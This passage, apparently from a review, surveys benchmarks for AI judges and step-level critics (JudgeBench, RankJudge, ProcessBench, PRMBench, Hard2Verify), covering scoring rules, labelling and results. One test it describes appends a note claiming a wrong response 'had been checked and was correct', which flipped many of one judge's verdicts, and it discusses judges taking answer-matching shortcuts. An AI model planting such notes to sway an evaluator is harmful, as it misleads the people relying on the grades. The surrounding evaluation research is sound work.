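The five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models match much more powerful language models, since the best one equals Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a reward model always gives the same verdict on a pair, so it can't lose points for inconsistency, as Claude can. If Claude changed its verdict on 10% of the pairs, it would be right 69% of the time when shown each pair only once, while the reward model would stay at 64%. On coding, four of the five reward models got 21 of the 42 pairs right, which is chance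 level for a reward model.

Using reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, raised scores the most. Longer reasoning also helped the same model. o3-mini rose from 70.6% at low effort to 80.9% at high effort, though even then it got nearly a third of the knowledge pairs wrong.

### Scores in 2026

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning on. The scoring is slightly more lenient than JudgeBench's original rule, because it averages a judge's probabilities over the two answer orders instead of marking every changed choice as wrong. The difference is small, since Opus changed its choice on only 2.6% of pairs and GPT-5.6 on 1.4%. Under the original rule, Opus would score between 92.1% and 94.7%, at least 11 points above o3-mini. Opus chose correctly on 94% of the knowledge pairs and 98% of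 the coding pairs.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, got similar results when they presented each pair in only one order. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 93.1%, ahead of GPT-5.4 (90.9%), Claude Sonnet 5 (88.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (87.4%). GPT-6 Astra also scored about 95% on the separate set of pairs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated.

JudgeBench is therefore saturated for the best reasoning models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 differ by five or six pairs, too few to say which is the better judge. The test still separates models that answer without reasoning. GPT-5.6 drops to 84.4% when reasoning is off, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 70.1%. Skywork's newer reward model, with 8 billion parameters, reached only 71.1% in the tests by Li and colleagues.

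Reasoning matters more than model size on JudgeBench. Subramanian tested Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It scored 65.6% when it had to answer immediately and 84.0% when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of almost two minutes per verdict.

### Solving the question instead of judging the reasoning

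JudgeBench uses outcome labels, so a judge can ignore the reasoning in both responses, solve the question itself and pick the response whose final answer matches its own. The Arena-Hard prompt instructs the judge to begin by answering the question itself.

Subramanian measures how well this shortcut works using 14 decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. GPT-5.6 first solved each question and wrote either its final answer or a summary of one to three sentences. The decision model then saw one response at a time and had to judge whether the response's final answer agreed with GPT-5.6's, which was labeled in the prompt as a trusted solution. It didn't have to assess any reasoning or compare the two responses.

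Kev-4B, the weakest of the 14 in the ordinary test, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. Eleven of the models reached between 90.3% and 93.4%, statistically level with Opus 5.5. The results by category, in percent, show where the method falls short:

| Category | Kev-4B choosing between two responses | Kev-4B matching answers | Opus 5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 66 | 86 | 94 |
| Reasoning | 67 | 93 | 96 |
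| Mathematics | 73 | 91 | 92 |
| Coding | 57 | 79 | 98 |

In mathematics, matching is almost as good as the strongest judge. It works less well for code, probably because two correct programs can look quite different and a short summary isn't enough to tell whether either one works.

The experiment shows that answer-matching is enough for a high score, but not that Opus or GPT-5.6 gets its score this way. There is some indirect evidence that judges rely on answers. Tan and colleagues found that a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same questions. They also had to shorten the responses for PandaLM and JudgeLM, which accept only 2,048 tokens. Both judges did better when given the ends of the responses, where the final answers usually are, than when given the beginnings.

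Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared JEV, a commercial decision model, with GPT-6 Astra on different tasks. The two were about equally good at deciding whether supplied evidence supported an answer, which a judge can do from the text alone. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out the right answer, JEV scored 78.6%, more than 14 points below GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer who couldn't see the labels or the judges' choices then examined the 69 pairs on which the two models disagreed. The reviewer sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with JEV on one, leaving 11 undecided, so bad labels don't explain the gap.

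How much the shortcut matters depends on what the judge is for. If the aim is to grade many responses to one question, matching saves money. Subramanian had judges pick the best of 16 responses, and JEV with one reference answer from GPT-5.6 did about as well as GPT-5.6 judging all 16 itself, at roughly a sixteenth of the cost. But if the aim is to get one good answer, a judge that can solve the question could submit its own. The method fails on questions the judge can't solve, which are the ones where people most need a critic.

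JudgeBench also doesn't show whether a judge would object to a bad argument for the right answer. Suppose one response reaches the right option through bad reasoning, as the yo-yo solution does, and the other reasons well until a slip in its last line. JudgeBench labels the first as the better response, so a judge that prefers the second for its argument is scored as wrong.

A judge with a good score can still be easy to fool. In one test, Subramanian added a note to the end of the wrong response stating that the response had been checked and was correct. Mercury-Decide, a decision model that scored 79.7% on JudgeBench, reversed 49.0% of its correct verdicts, while DReX-Max, which scored 83.7%, reversed none.

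### Harder pairs and stricter credit

Some other tests give the judge the same task but make the choice harder. RewardBench 2 offers four responses instead of two, which lowers the chance level to 25%. Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on it in Subramanian's sample. JudgeBench keeps style roughly constant within a pair, but RM-Bench varies it on purpose, so the wrong response is sometimes the more elaborate one. In tests by Li and colleagues, this lowered JEV's accuracy from 85.4% to 76.6%, but it had little effect on the strongest judges, such as GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

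*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the judge compare two conversations instead of two answers. In both, a user and an assistant discuss the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report. One conversation contains a single planted flaw in one of the assistant's turns. The judge has to name the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right. The seven types include contradicting an earlier statement, inventing an answer that isn't in the document, and forgetting an instruction. With five turns per conversation, a blind guess has a 1 in 70 chance of success (2 × 5 × 7).

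Planted flaws can be too easy to spot. Subramanian also used a set of pairs in which fallacious reasoning had been inserted into the better response. Kev-4B rejected that response 97% of the time, but scored only 66.6% on JudgeBench's natural errors. To guard against this, RankJudge writes the two conversations separately, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the one passage that differs. Both conversations also put the assistant in the same difficult situation. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in the good conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant says so. The flawed turn must also match the other turns in tone and length.

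GPT-5.5 writes the conversations, and no human labels the pairs. The model then checks that the plan makes sense, that the flaw appears only in the intended turn, and that the document supports every other claim. Of 1,200 planned pairs, 821 passed these checks.

To measure difficulty, Tang and colleagues rate judges and pairs on one scale, much as chess players are rated. Each judge *j* and each pair *q* gets a positive strength θ, and the model assumes that

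P(judge *j* is right about pair *q*) = θ*ⱼ* / (θ*ⱼ* + θ*_q*).

A pair gets a high difficulty rating if strong judges get it wrong. Pairs on which all judges do equally well or badly don't help rank the judges, so 118 such pairs are removed, leaving 703. The hardest 5% of the remaining pairs are also removed, because a pair that nearly every judge gets wrong may be mislabeled. The selection has to be redone whenever the set of judges changes.

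The researchers checked a random 120 of the 703 pairs by hand and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the hardest. That is an error rate of 14%, though they call it low. At that rate, the 583 pairs they didn't check would contain about 83 more. Removing the hardest 5% took out 34 pairs, so even if all of those were bad, around 50 would remain among the final 652. That is probably tolerable for ranking judges whose abilities differ widely, but it would make the best ones harder to tell apart.

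The 21 models tested so far span almost 1,200 points on the chess-style scale. A judge rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of being right about the same pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 1,959 points, GPT-5.5 follows with 1,867, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, is last with 762. Weak judges often fall back on "evasion" as the label for a flaw, and the weakest chose it 42 percentage points too often.

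GPT-5.5 ranked second partly because it wrote the test. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept nearly the same order. JudgeBench also relies on a single generator, GPT-4o, but its pairs are thought to be harder for that model to judge. A plausible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o failed to detect its mistakes as it made them, whereas GPT-5.5 wrote its flaws deliberately and may be able to detect flaws like those it writes on request.

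RankJudge's scoring rule removes much of the shortcut that JudgeBench leaves open, because a judge has to identify where the flaw is. It also has to name the type of flaw, but dropping that requirement hardly changes the ranking of judges. However, RankJudge's flaws are in how an assistant handles a conversation, and a judge that can spot a forgotten instruction might still miss a false identity in a proof.

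## Finding the first wrong step: ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team released ProcessBench in December 2024. Each item is a mathematics problem with a solution written by a language model. The errors that critics have to find include false identities.

The critic receives a problem *P* and a solution *S* = {*s*₀, …, *s*ₙ₋₁}, and returns one index *i* from {−1, 0, …, *n* − 1}. An index of 0 or more means that the earliest error is in step *sᵢ*, and −1 means that every step is correct. Only an exact match counts, so replying 3 instead of 2 for the cosine solution scores no better than replying −1.

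An error can be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. The standard is fairly strict because a step can reach a true conclusion and still count as wrong if it lacks justification.

The task stops at the first error because annotators could reasonably disagree about steps that build on a mistake, such as step 3 of the cosine solution. How they would mark those steps doesn't affect where the first error is. But a critic gets no credit for finding a second, unrelated mistake later in the solution.

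### Collecting and labelling the solutions

The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Of the 3,400 solutions, 400 are for GSM8K problems and 1,000 are for problems from each of the other three. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH are the hardest, with olympiad-level problems.

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues left four of the less accurate models out of the two olympiad-level subsets. As in CriticBench, all the errors are natural.

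Some generators start a new paragraph after every line, while others put several deductions into one. To make the steps comparable, ProcessBench removed all line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new paragraph breaks without changing the content. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and ProcessBench dropped any solution whose final answer changed. The average solution has about five steps in GSM8K and nearly nine in OlympiadBench.

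They then picked equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and gave each one to three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics. Even these experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so they received the reference answer and a reference solution, which the critics don't get, and were told to check every step anyway. If the three annotators disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three agreed. The benchmark excludes the solutions on which no three annotators agreed, about 30% of the total.

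### Right answers with a wrong step

The annotators found errors in many solutions that an answer key would have passed:

| Subset | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | Solutions with a right answer | Right answer but a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |
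| All | 2,221 | 1,179 | 1,700 | 521 (30.6%) |

Solutions that reach the right answer are almost always sound on GSM8K, but about half of them contain an error on Omni-MATH. The rate of such errors rose with difficulty for every generator, and no single model had an unusually high rate. Some of these errors may be gaps in the argument rather than false statements, but the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two. The percentages also describe open models from 2024, so the rate for newer generators could be quite different.

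The finding matters for training because a common method rewards any solution whose final answer matches the key. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, about half of these rewards would go to solutions that contain an error. Zheng and colleagues see this as a limitation of training on answers alone. The method still works, and Pandit and colleagues credit it with driving open-source progress in mathematical reasoning. As long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than bad reasoning does, the reward favours sound reasoning overall. But a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of valid reasoning as problems get harder, and a proof may have no final answer to check.

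A judge can do well on JudgeBench by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. This shortcut is usually available on ProcessBench too, since Pandit and colleagues count only 10.3% of the benchmark as open-ended, but it is also limited by flawed solutions that reach the right answer. On Omni-MATH, a critic that approved every solution with a right answer and located the error in all the others would correctly judge 500 of the 759 flawed solutions (65.9%). OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini correctly judged 568 (74.8%). At least 68 of those had right answers, so o1-mini must have done more than compare answers.

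### Balanced F1 and the two ways to fail

ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed items (*a*) and accuracy on correct items (*b*) into a balanced F1:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Llama-3.3-70B, for example, located the error in 28.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and approved 90.5% of the correct ones. Its score on that subset is

2 × 28.2 × 90.5 / (28.2 + 90.5) = 43.0.

The ordinary average of the two accuracies would have been 59.4, but a balanced F1 can never be more than twice the lower one. The overall ProcessBench score is the unweighted average of the four subset scores, so GSM8K's 400 solutions count as much as the 1,000 in each of the other subsets.

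Here are some of the 2024 results, in percent:

| Critic | Omni-MATH, flawed items | Omni-MATH, correct items | Omni-MATH, balanced F1 | Average of four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 74.8 | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7 | 68.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 65.6 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.6 | 90.9 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 90.5 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
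| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 19.0 | 96.3 | 31.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.9 | 98.3 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

The last two rows are the pair from the first section that fail in opposite ways, and balanced F1 puts both near zero.

Most of the larger models tended to accept solutions as correct. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, trained specifically for mathematics, missed or misplaced four out of five errors on Omni-MATH. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in newer experiments, where detecting errors was generally harder than recognising correct solutions. The format contributes to this because the critic only has to reply −1 for a correct solution, but for a flawed one it has to notice the error and pick the right step out of perhaps nine.

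For the same reason, blind guessing scores much lower here than on CriticBench or JudgeBench. If a critic replies −1 with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of *n* steps at random, its expected accuracy is *q* on correct items and (1 − *q*)/*n* on flawed ones. With nine steps, the best strategy is to reply −1 a quarter of the time, which gives accuracies of 25% and 8.3% and a balanced F1 of 12.5.

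Llama-3.1-8B falls far below that, yet it located 32.0% of the errors on Omni-MATH, whereas picking steps at random would have located about 12%. It may have some ability to find errors that is hard to see because it reports them so constantly. But many errors occur early in a solution (in steps 1 to 5 in the two olympiad-level subsets), so a model that usually named an early step would also beat random picking.

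### Why estimated step labels made poor critics

ProcessBench should suit PRMs, since they already score individual steps. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below a threshold. In 2024, though, open PRMs did worse than the best prompted general models. Math-Shepherd, a widely used PRM with 7 billion parameters, averaged 31.5. Badly chosen thresholds weren't the main cause. When Zheng and colleagues picked the best threshold for each subset for two PRMs from the company Skywork, the larger one rose only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench.

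The labels were a more likely cause. Math-Shepherd was trained on automatic estimates of whether a step can still lead to the right answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM of the same size on PRM800K, a set of step labels that people made for OpenAI, and it averaged 56.5. However, the two PRMs also started from different base models.

A follow-up from the same team separates the effect of the labels more carefully. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on four sets of labels and compared their balanced F1 on ProcessBench:

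| Source of the step labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's estimates | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| The team's own estimates | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

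The human labels gave the best average with the least data. They covered only MATH problems, yet the resulting PRM also did best on the two olympiad-level subsets. Part of its advantage could come from the solutions themselves, because the human-labelled samples contain different solutions from the others. The two middle rows are a cleaner comparison because they use the same solutions with different labels. In those rows, training on the model's verdicts scored 6.4 points higher than training on the estimates.

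Zhang and colleagues point out that the estimates can be wrong in both directions. They made their own by running eight continuations from each step. A bad step can be counted as good if, in one of those continuations, the model repairs an earlier mistake or reaches the right answer through another mistake. On a hard problem, all eight continuations can fail even after a good step, so the step is counted as bad.

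The results on Omni-MATH fit both kinds of mistake. The PRM trained on the team's own estimates located only 12.1% of the errors and marked a step as wrong in nearly half of the correct solutions. On GSM8K, where models rarely reach a right answer through bad reasoning, it scored higher than the PRM trained on human labels.

To fix this, the team kept a training solution only if the estimates and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct placed the first error in the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting PRM did about as well as one trained on all the model's verdicts. The released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72B version score 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

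More recent work has not settled how much supervision a PRM needs. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM did best overall, which the paper credits to that model's large-scale step supervision. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that a PRM trained without step labels beat a prompted model by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. This shows that training without step labels can improve on prompting, but not that it can replace good labels.

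### Eight answers against one

Zheng and colleagues conclude that QwQ-32B-Preview, the best open model they tested, is competitive with GPT-4o as a critic. It scored almost ten points higher in the main results, but the test conditions differed. Each open model answered every item eight times, and its most common answer counted. GPT-4o answered each item once, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

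The appendix also gives greedy results for the open models, and averaging them over the four subsets changes the picture:

| Critic | One greedy answer | Majority of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55.1 | 58.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1 | 5.1 |

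With one greedy answer each, QwQ scores almost 13 points below GPT-4o and also below two older-style open models. But greedy decoding may understate QwQ's ability. Models that write long reasoning can get stuck repeating themselves when they always take the most probable token, and QwQ approved only 31.9% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions this way, compared with 54.6% after voting. A fairer test would have compared single sampled answers or used voting for GPT-4o too. The published results don't show whether QwQ or GPT-4o was the better critic with equal compute.

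Voting doesn't help every critic, because it reinforces whatever answer a model already tends to give. Llama-3.1-8B approved 17.1% of the correct GSM8K solutions when it answered once and 6.2% when it voted. The comparison with o1-mini is less doubtful, because o1-mini answered only once and still beat QwQ's vote over eight answers by 16 points.

### Scores in 2026

ProcessBench scores have improved less than one would expect from the general progress since 2024. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested newer general models with their reasoning mode off and on:

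| Critic | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |

Small models have gained the most. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B scores higher than the 71.5 that QwQ reached with eight votes, though it has only an eighth of QwQ's parameters. Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly benefits from its reasoning mode.

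Among PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B from January 2025 still leads the comparison by Sun and colleagues with 78.3, just ahead of Universal-PRM-7B at 77.8. Newer designs write an analysis of each step before scoring it. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3 for GenPRM-7B and 75.8 for the 14-billion-parameter version of its own model, also called GPRM. The smaller GPRM, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also scores 74.3, less than a point above the ordinary Qwen3-4B with reasoning on. However, those two results come from separate studies and may involve different versions of Qwen3-4B.

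None of these scores reaches the 87.9 that o1-mini got in 2024. o1-mini is probably not a better critic than GPT-5.5, so the test conditions or the labels may account for some of the gap. Llama-3.3-70B, the only general model tested in both studies, scored 52.6 in 2026 and 55.1 with a single greedy answer in 2024, so the newer conditions look slightly harsher. The printed prompt may be one reason, because it describes the steps as numbered from 0 but labels the first one 1. If Sun and colleagues also used that prompt for ProcessBench, some replies could have identified the right step but given a number that was off by one. Still, Llama's 2.5-point drop is too small to explain GPT-5.5's result.

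GPT-5.5 also seems to flag errors early. On LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of science and logic problems, it named a step before the labelled error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions with reasoning off, compared with 24.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scoring counts every such reply as a false alarm, even if the critic has found a real error that the annotators missed.

ProcessBench still separates these models, so it isn't saturated the way JudgeBench is. But Sun and colleagues tested only two proprietary models, neither among the strongest of late 2026, so the current leaders may well score higher.

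### Where an error begins and where it shows

A critic can tell that a solution is wrong without knowing where the error is. In the cosine example, cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, so some step lost a minus sign, but the signs alone don't show which step.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that many verifiers are badly suited to finding the first wrong step. These verifiers read a solution from the start, check whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted, and report the first step they reject. If a mistake looks plausible when it is made, they accept it and may only reject a later step, where the consequences become obvious.

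The formal argument uses two signals for each step *i*. *Iᵢ* is 1 if the step follows from what comes before it, and *Oᵢ* is 1 if it gives the next step a valid basis. A forward verifier stops at

τ_forward = the first *i* with *Iᵢ* = 0,

while a verifier that looks both ways stops at

τ_both = the first *i* with *Iᵢ* = 0 or *Oᵢ* = 0.

The second stop can't come later than the first, because anything that triggers the first also triggers the second. It can come earlier, because other things trigger it too. If every step seems to follow from the previous ones but step 1 doesn't support step 2, then τ_both is 1 and the forward verifier never stops. Two solutions can have identical *I* signals and different *O* signals, so no rule that uses only the *I* signals can always find τ_both.

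These results follow almost directly from the definitions. They show that looking ahead can flag a problem earlier, but not that it flags the right step, since either step in a bad transition may be at fault. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add a stage to their method, PRO, in which a language model shortlists up to five suspect steps and rewrites each one. It then checks whether each rewrite removes the inconsistency and uses the results to choose the most likely source.

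PRO made little difference on ProcessBench. Wang and colleagues compared it with GoV, a method that only checks forwards, using four general models on the GSM8K subset. Calculated from the accuracies they report, PRO's balanced F1 was 0.2 points lower than GoV's with one model and 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with the other three. GSM8K solutions have only about five steps, so an error can affect few later steps.

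The benefit was clearer on longer chains of reasoning. In a synthetic arithmetic task with planted errors, PRO was a point behind GoV on the shortest problems and ten points ahead on the longest (56.5 to 46.6). In a medical test, it found more of the planted errors with all four models but rejected more of the correct solutions. With Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on flawed items rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, while accuracy on correct items fell from 81.8% to 71.1%.

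One of the medical cases is a question about what is damaging the insulin-producing cells of a ten-year-old boy with newly diagnosed diabetes. The planted error is in step 2, which commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4, on genetic risk and immune cells, are medically sound. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is nonsense because furosemide is a diuretic drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV flagged step 5, while PRO flagged step 2, which matches the label. But it's hard to see how the furosemide error follows from the unsupported claim in step 2. It could just as well be a separate error, in which case GoV missed the first error rather than mistaking a consequence of it for the error itself.

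The objection applies more to verifiers that judge each step without seeing later ones, including many PRMs, than to ProcessBench itself. The benchmark's annotators had the whole solution when they looked for the earliest error, and prompted critics are given the whole solution too. This may partly explain why prompted critics did better than PRMs in 2024.

The GPRM experiments by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues support the idea that later steps help. Without access to later steps, their model placed the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong step in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. With access, the share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7%. In a separate comparison, removing the later steps lowered the model's ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 56.3. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues think that a PRM without the later steps often flags an error too early because it mistakes an exploratory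 detour for one, whereas Wang and colleagues worry that it flags errors too late. The later steps may also help because they include the final answer, which could alert the model that there is an error to look for.

ProcessBench's accuracy on flawed items treats an error placed at the wrong step the same as an error the critic missed. When GPRM was not given the later steps, about three quarters of its failures were errors it detected but placed at the wrong step.

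## Judging every step: PRMBench and Hard2Verify

A critic can get full marks on ProcessBench without judging anything after the first error. But someone who wants to repair a long proof, or to reward its sound parts in training, also needs to know which later steps are still valid. PRMBench and Hard2Verify therefore label every step. PRMBench plants errors in correct solutions, while Hard2Verify collects errors that strong models made on their own.

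### PRMBench and its nine categories

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* from fully correct solutions in the human-labelled PRM800K dataset. GPT-4o rewrote each solution to contain a particular kind of flaw. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. Items have 13.4 steps on average, about two of them wrong.

The scores below date from early 2025. The human scores come from three volunteers with bachelor's degrees, who worked through 450 of the items.

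| Category | What the critic has to notice | Humans | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | A step that is true but unnecessary | 80.2 | 68.5 | 50.4 |
| Non-circular logic | An argument that returns to where it started | 81.7 | 63.8 | 58.8 |
| Empirical soundness | A false statement | 84.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| Step consistency | A contradiction between two steps | 85.0 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
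| Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or assumption | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Deception resistance | A true statement subtly altered | 82.1 | 65.7 | 71.2 |
| Multi-solution consistency | Nothing, since every step is correct | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
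| Overall | | 83.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |

OpenAI's o1-mini also scored 68.8, though on a sample of only 394 items. The PRM in the last column matches the best general models overall but scores no better than guessing on redundancy. A PRM trained to spot incorrect steps isn't trained to flag steps that are true but redundant, so part of its gap to the human score reflects a different standard rather than missed mistakes.

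The score, called PRMScore, combines an F1 for finding wrong steps with an F1 for recognising correct ones. The accuracies that Song and colleagues publish reproduce their scores if the two have equal weight:

PRMScore = ½ F1(wrong steps) + ½ F1(correct steps)

Song and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing. A critic gets that score if it flags about 16% of steps at random, matching the share that are actually wrong. A critic that flips a coin for each step scores about 43, because most of its flags land on correct steps, and one that approves every step scores about 46.

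Half of PRMScore depends on recognising correct steps, which are the large majority, so the score hides much of the difference between critics. ReasonEval-7B, a PRM, approved 95.5% of the correct steps and caught 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o approved 82.9% and caught 58.2%. Their PRMScores are 60.0 and 66.8, but their balanced F1 scores would be about 35 and 68.

Two related tests ask for a reason as well as a location. In *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a model judges whether a solution to a grade-school problem is correct, names the first wrong step if there is one, and explains the error. Graders look at the explanation only if the verdict and the step are both right. The overall score is

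MR-Score = w₁ · max(0, MCC) + w₂ · (accuracy on the step) + w₃ · (accuracy on the reason),

where MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely the verdicts follow the true labels. It averages zero for verdicts unrelated to the truth, however often the critic objects, so it avoids the weakness of CriticBench's F1. MR-Ben, a 2024 successor with 5,975 items, uses the same approach on somewhat harder questions from sources such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

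### Planted errors against natural ones

The main argument for planting errors is that it gives researchers control over them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that researchers who collect natural errors have to pay experts to find them and can't choose which kinds they get, so it is hard to learn which kinds a critic misses. A researcher who breaks a correct proof on purpose knows where the flaw is and how serious it is.

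Language models can also plant errors at scale. In Ospanov and colleagues' TROJAN method, a model receives a correct proof, its marking scheme and a target mark. It inserts errors meant to lower the proof's score to that mark, then criticises and revises its work until they do. When experts graded 50 of these proofs, 83% of the target marks were within one point of theirs.

The main objection is that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. In one PRMBench item, the problem is to find the product (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8). The solution correctly reduces it to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). The next step is the planted flaw, which uses the formula for a *sum* of sines even though this is a product. The solution evaluates the sum incorrectly, notes that this doesn't help, still gives the correct answer of 1/8, and ends with the sentence "Therefore, the mistake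 didn't change the value of x."

A critic could catch this flaw just by reading the last line. The item also penalises a careful critic, because it labels a step "wrong" even though the sum formula stated there is correct as written. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking approved that step and lost credit. One item can't show how common such cases are, but Subramanian's tests also suggest that planted flaws are easier to catch, since Kev-4B caught planted fallacies far more often than natural errors.

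The choice between planted and natural errors also arises in tests with images and tools. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on VisualProcessBench, which has step labels for solutions to problems with images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.1 on a measure that, like PRMScore, averages two F1s, and misread images were the main source of wrong steps. For *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 plant one error in each of 10,000 arguments about images, but kept only 1,997 after 20 experts had spent 23 days checking them, so good planted errors can take a lot of expert work. The best model named the type of error correctly in 66.7% of cases, while human experts did so in 76% to 90%. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of error in 984 cases where a critic picks the better of two actions for a tool-using agent. Some of the wrong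 actions are a model's alternatives to one step of a correct run, and others come from runs that failed naturally. Many open models and PRMs trained for other tasks struggled to pass 55%, when guessing would score 50%.

### How Hard2Verify labels a proof

Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test critics on the hardest mathematics that models could then attempt, using naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. The 80 problems come from recent competitions, including 39 from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 12 from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates.

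GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code, and divided it into steps as they wrote. Pandit and colleagues removed badly formatted solutions, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. About 78.5% of the solutions are for open-ended problems such as proofs, a far larger share than in ProcessBench, so a critic usually can't succeed by solving the problem and comparing final answers.

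Fifty-two annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled the steps. They had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, or about 510 hours for the whole set. They labelled 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct, and the published percentages imply 42 out of 200 for the three models together.

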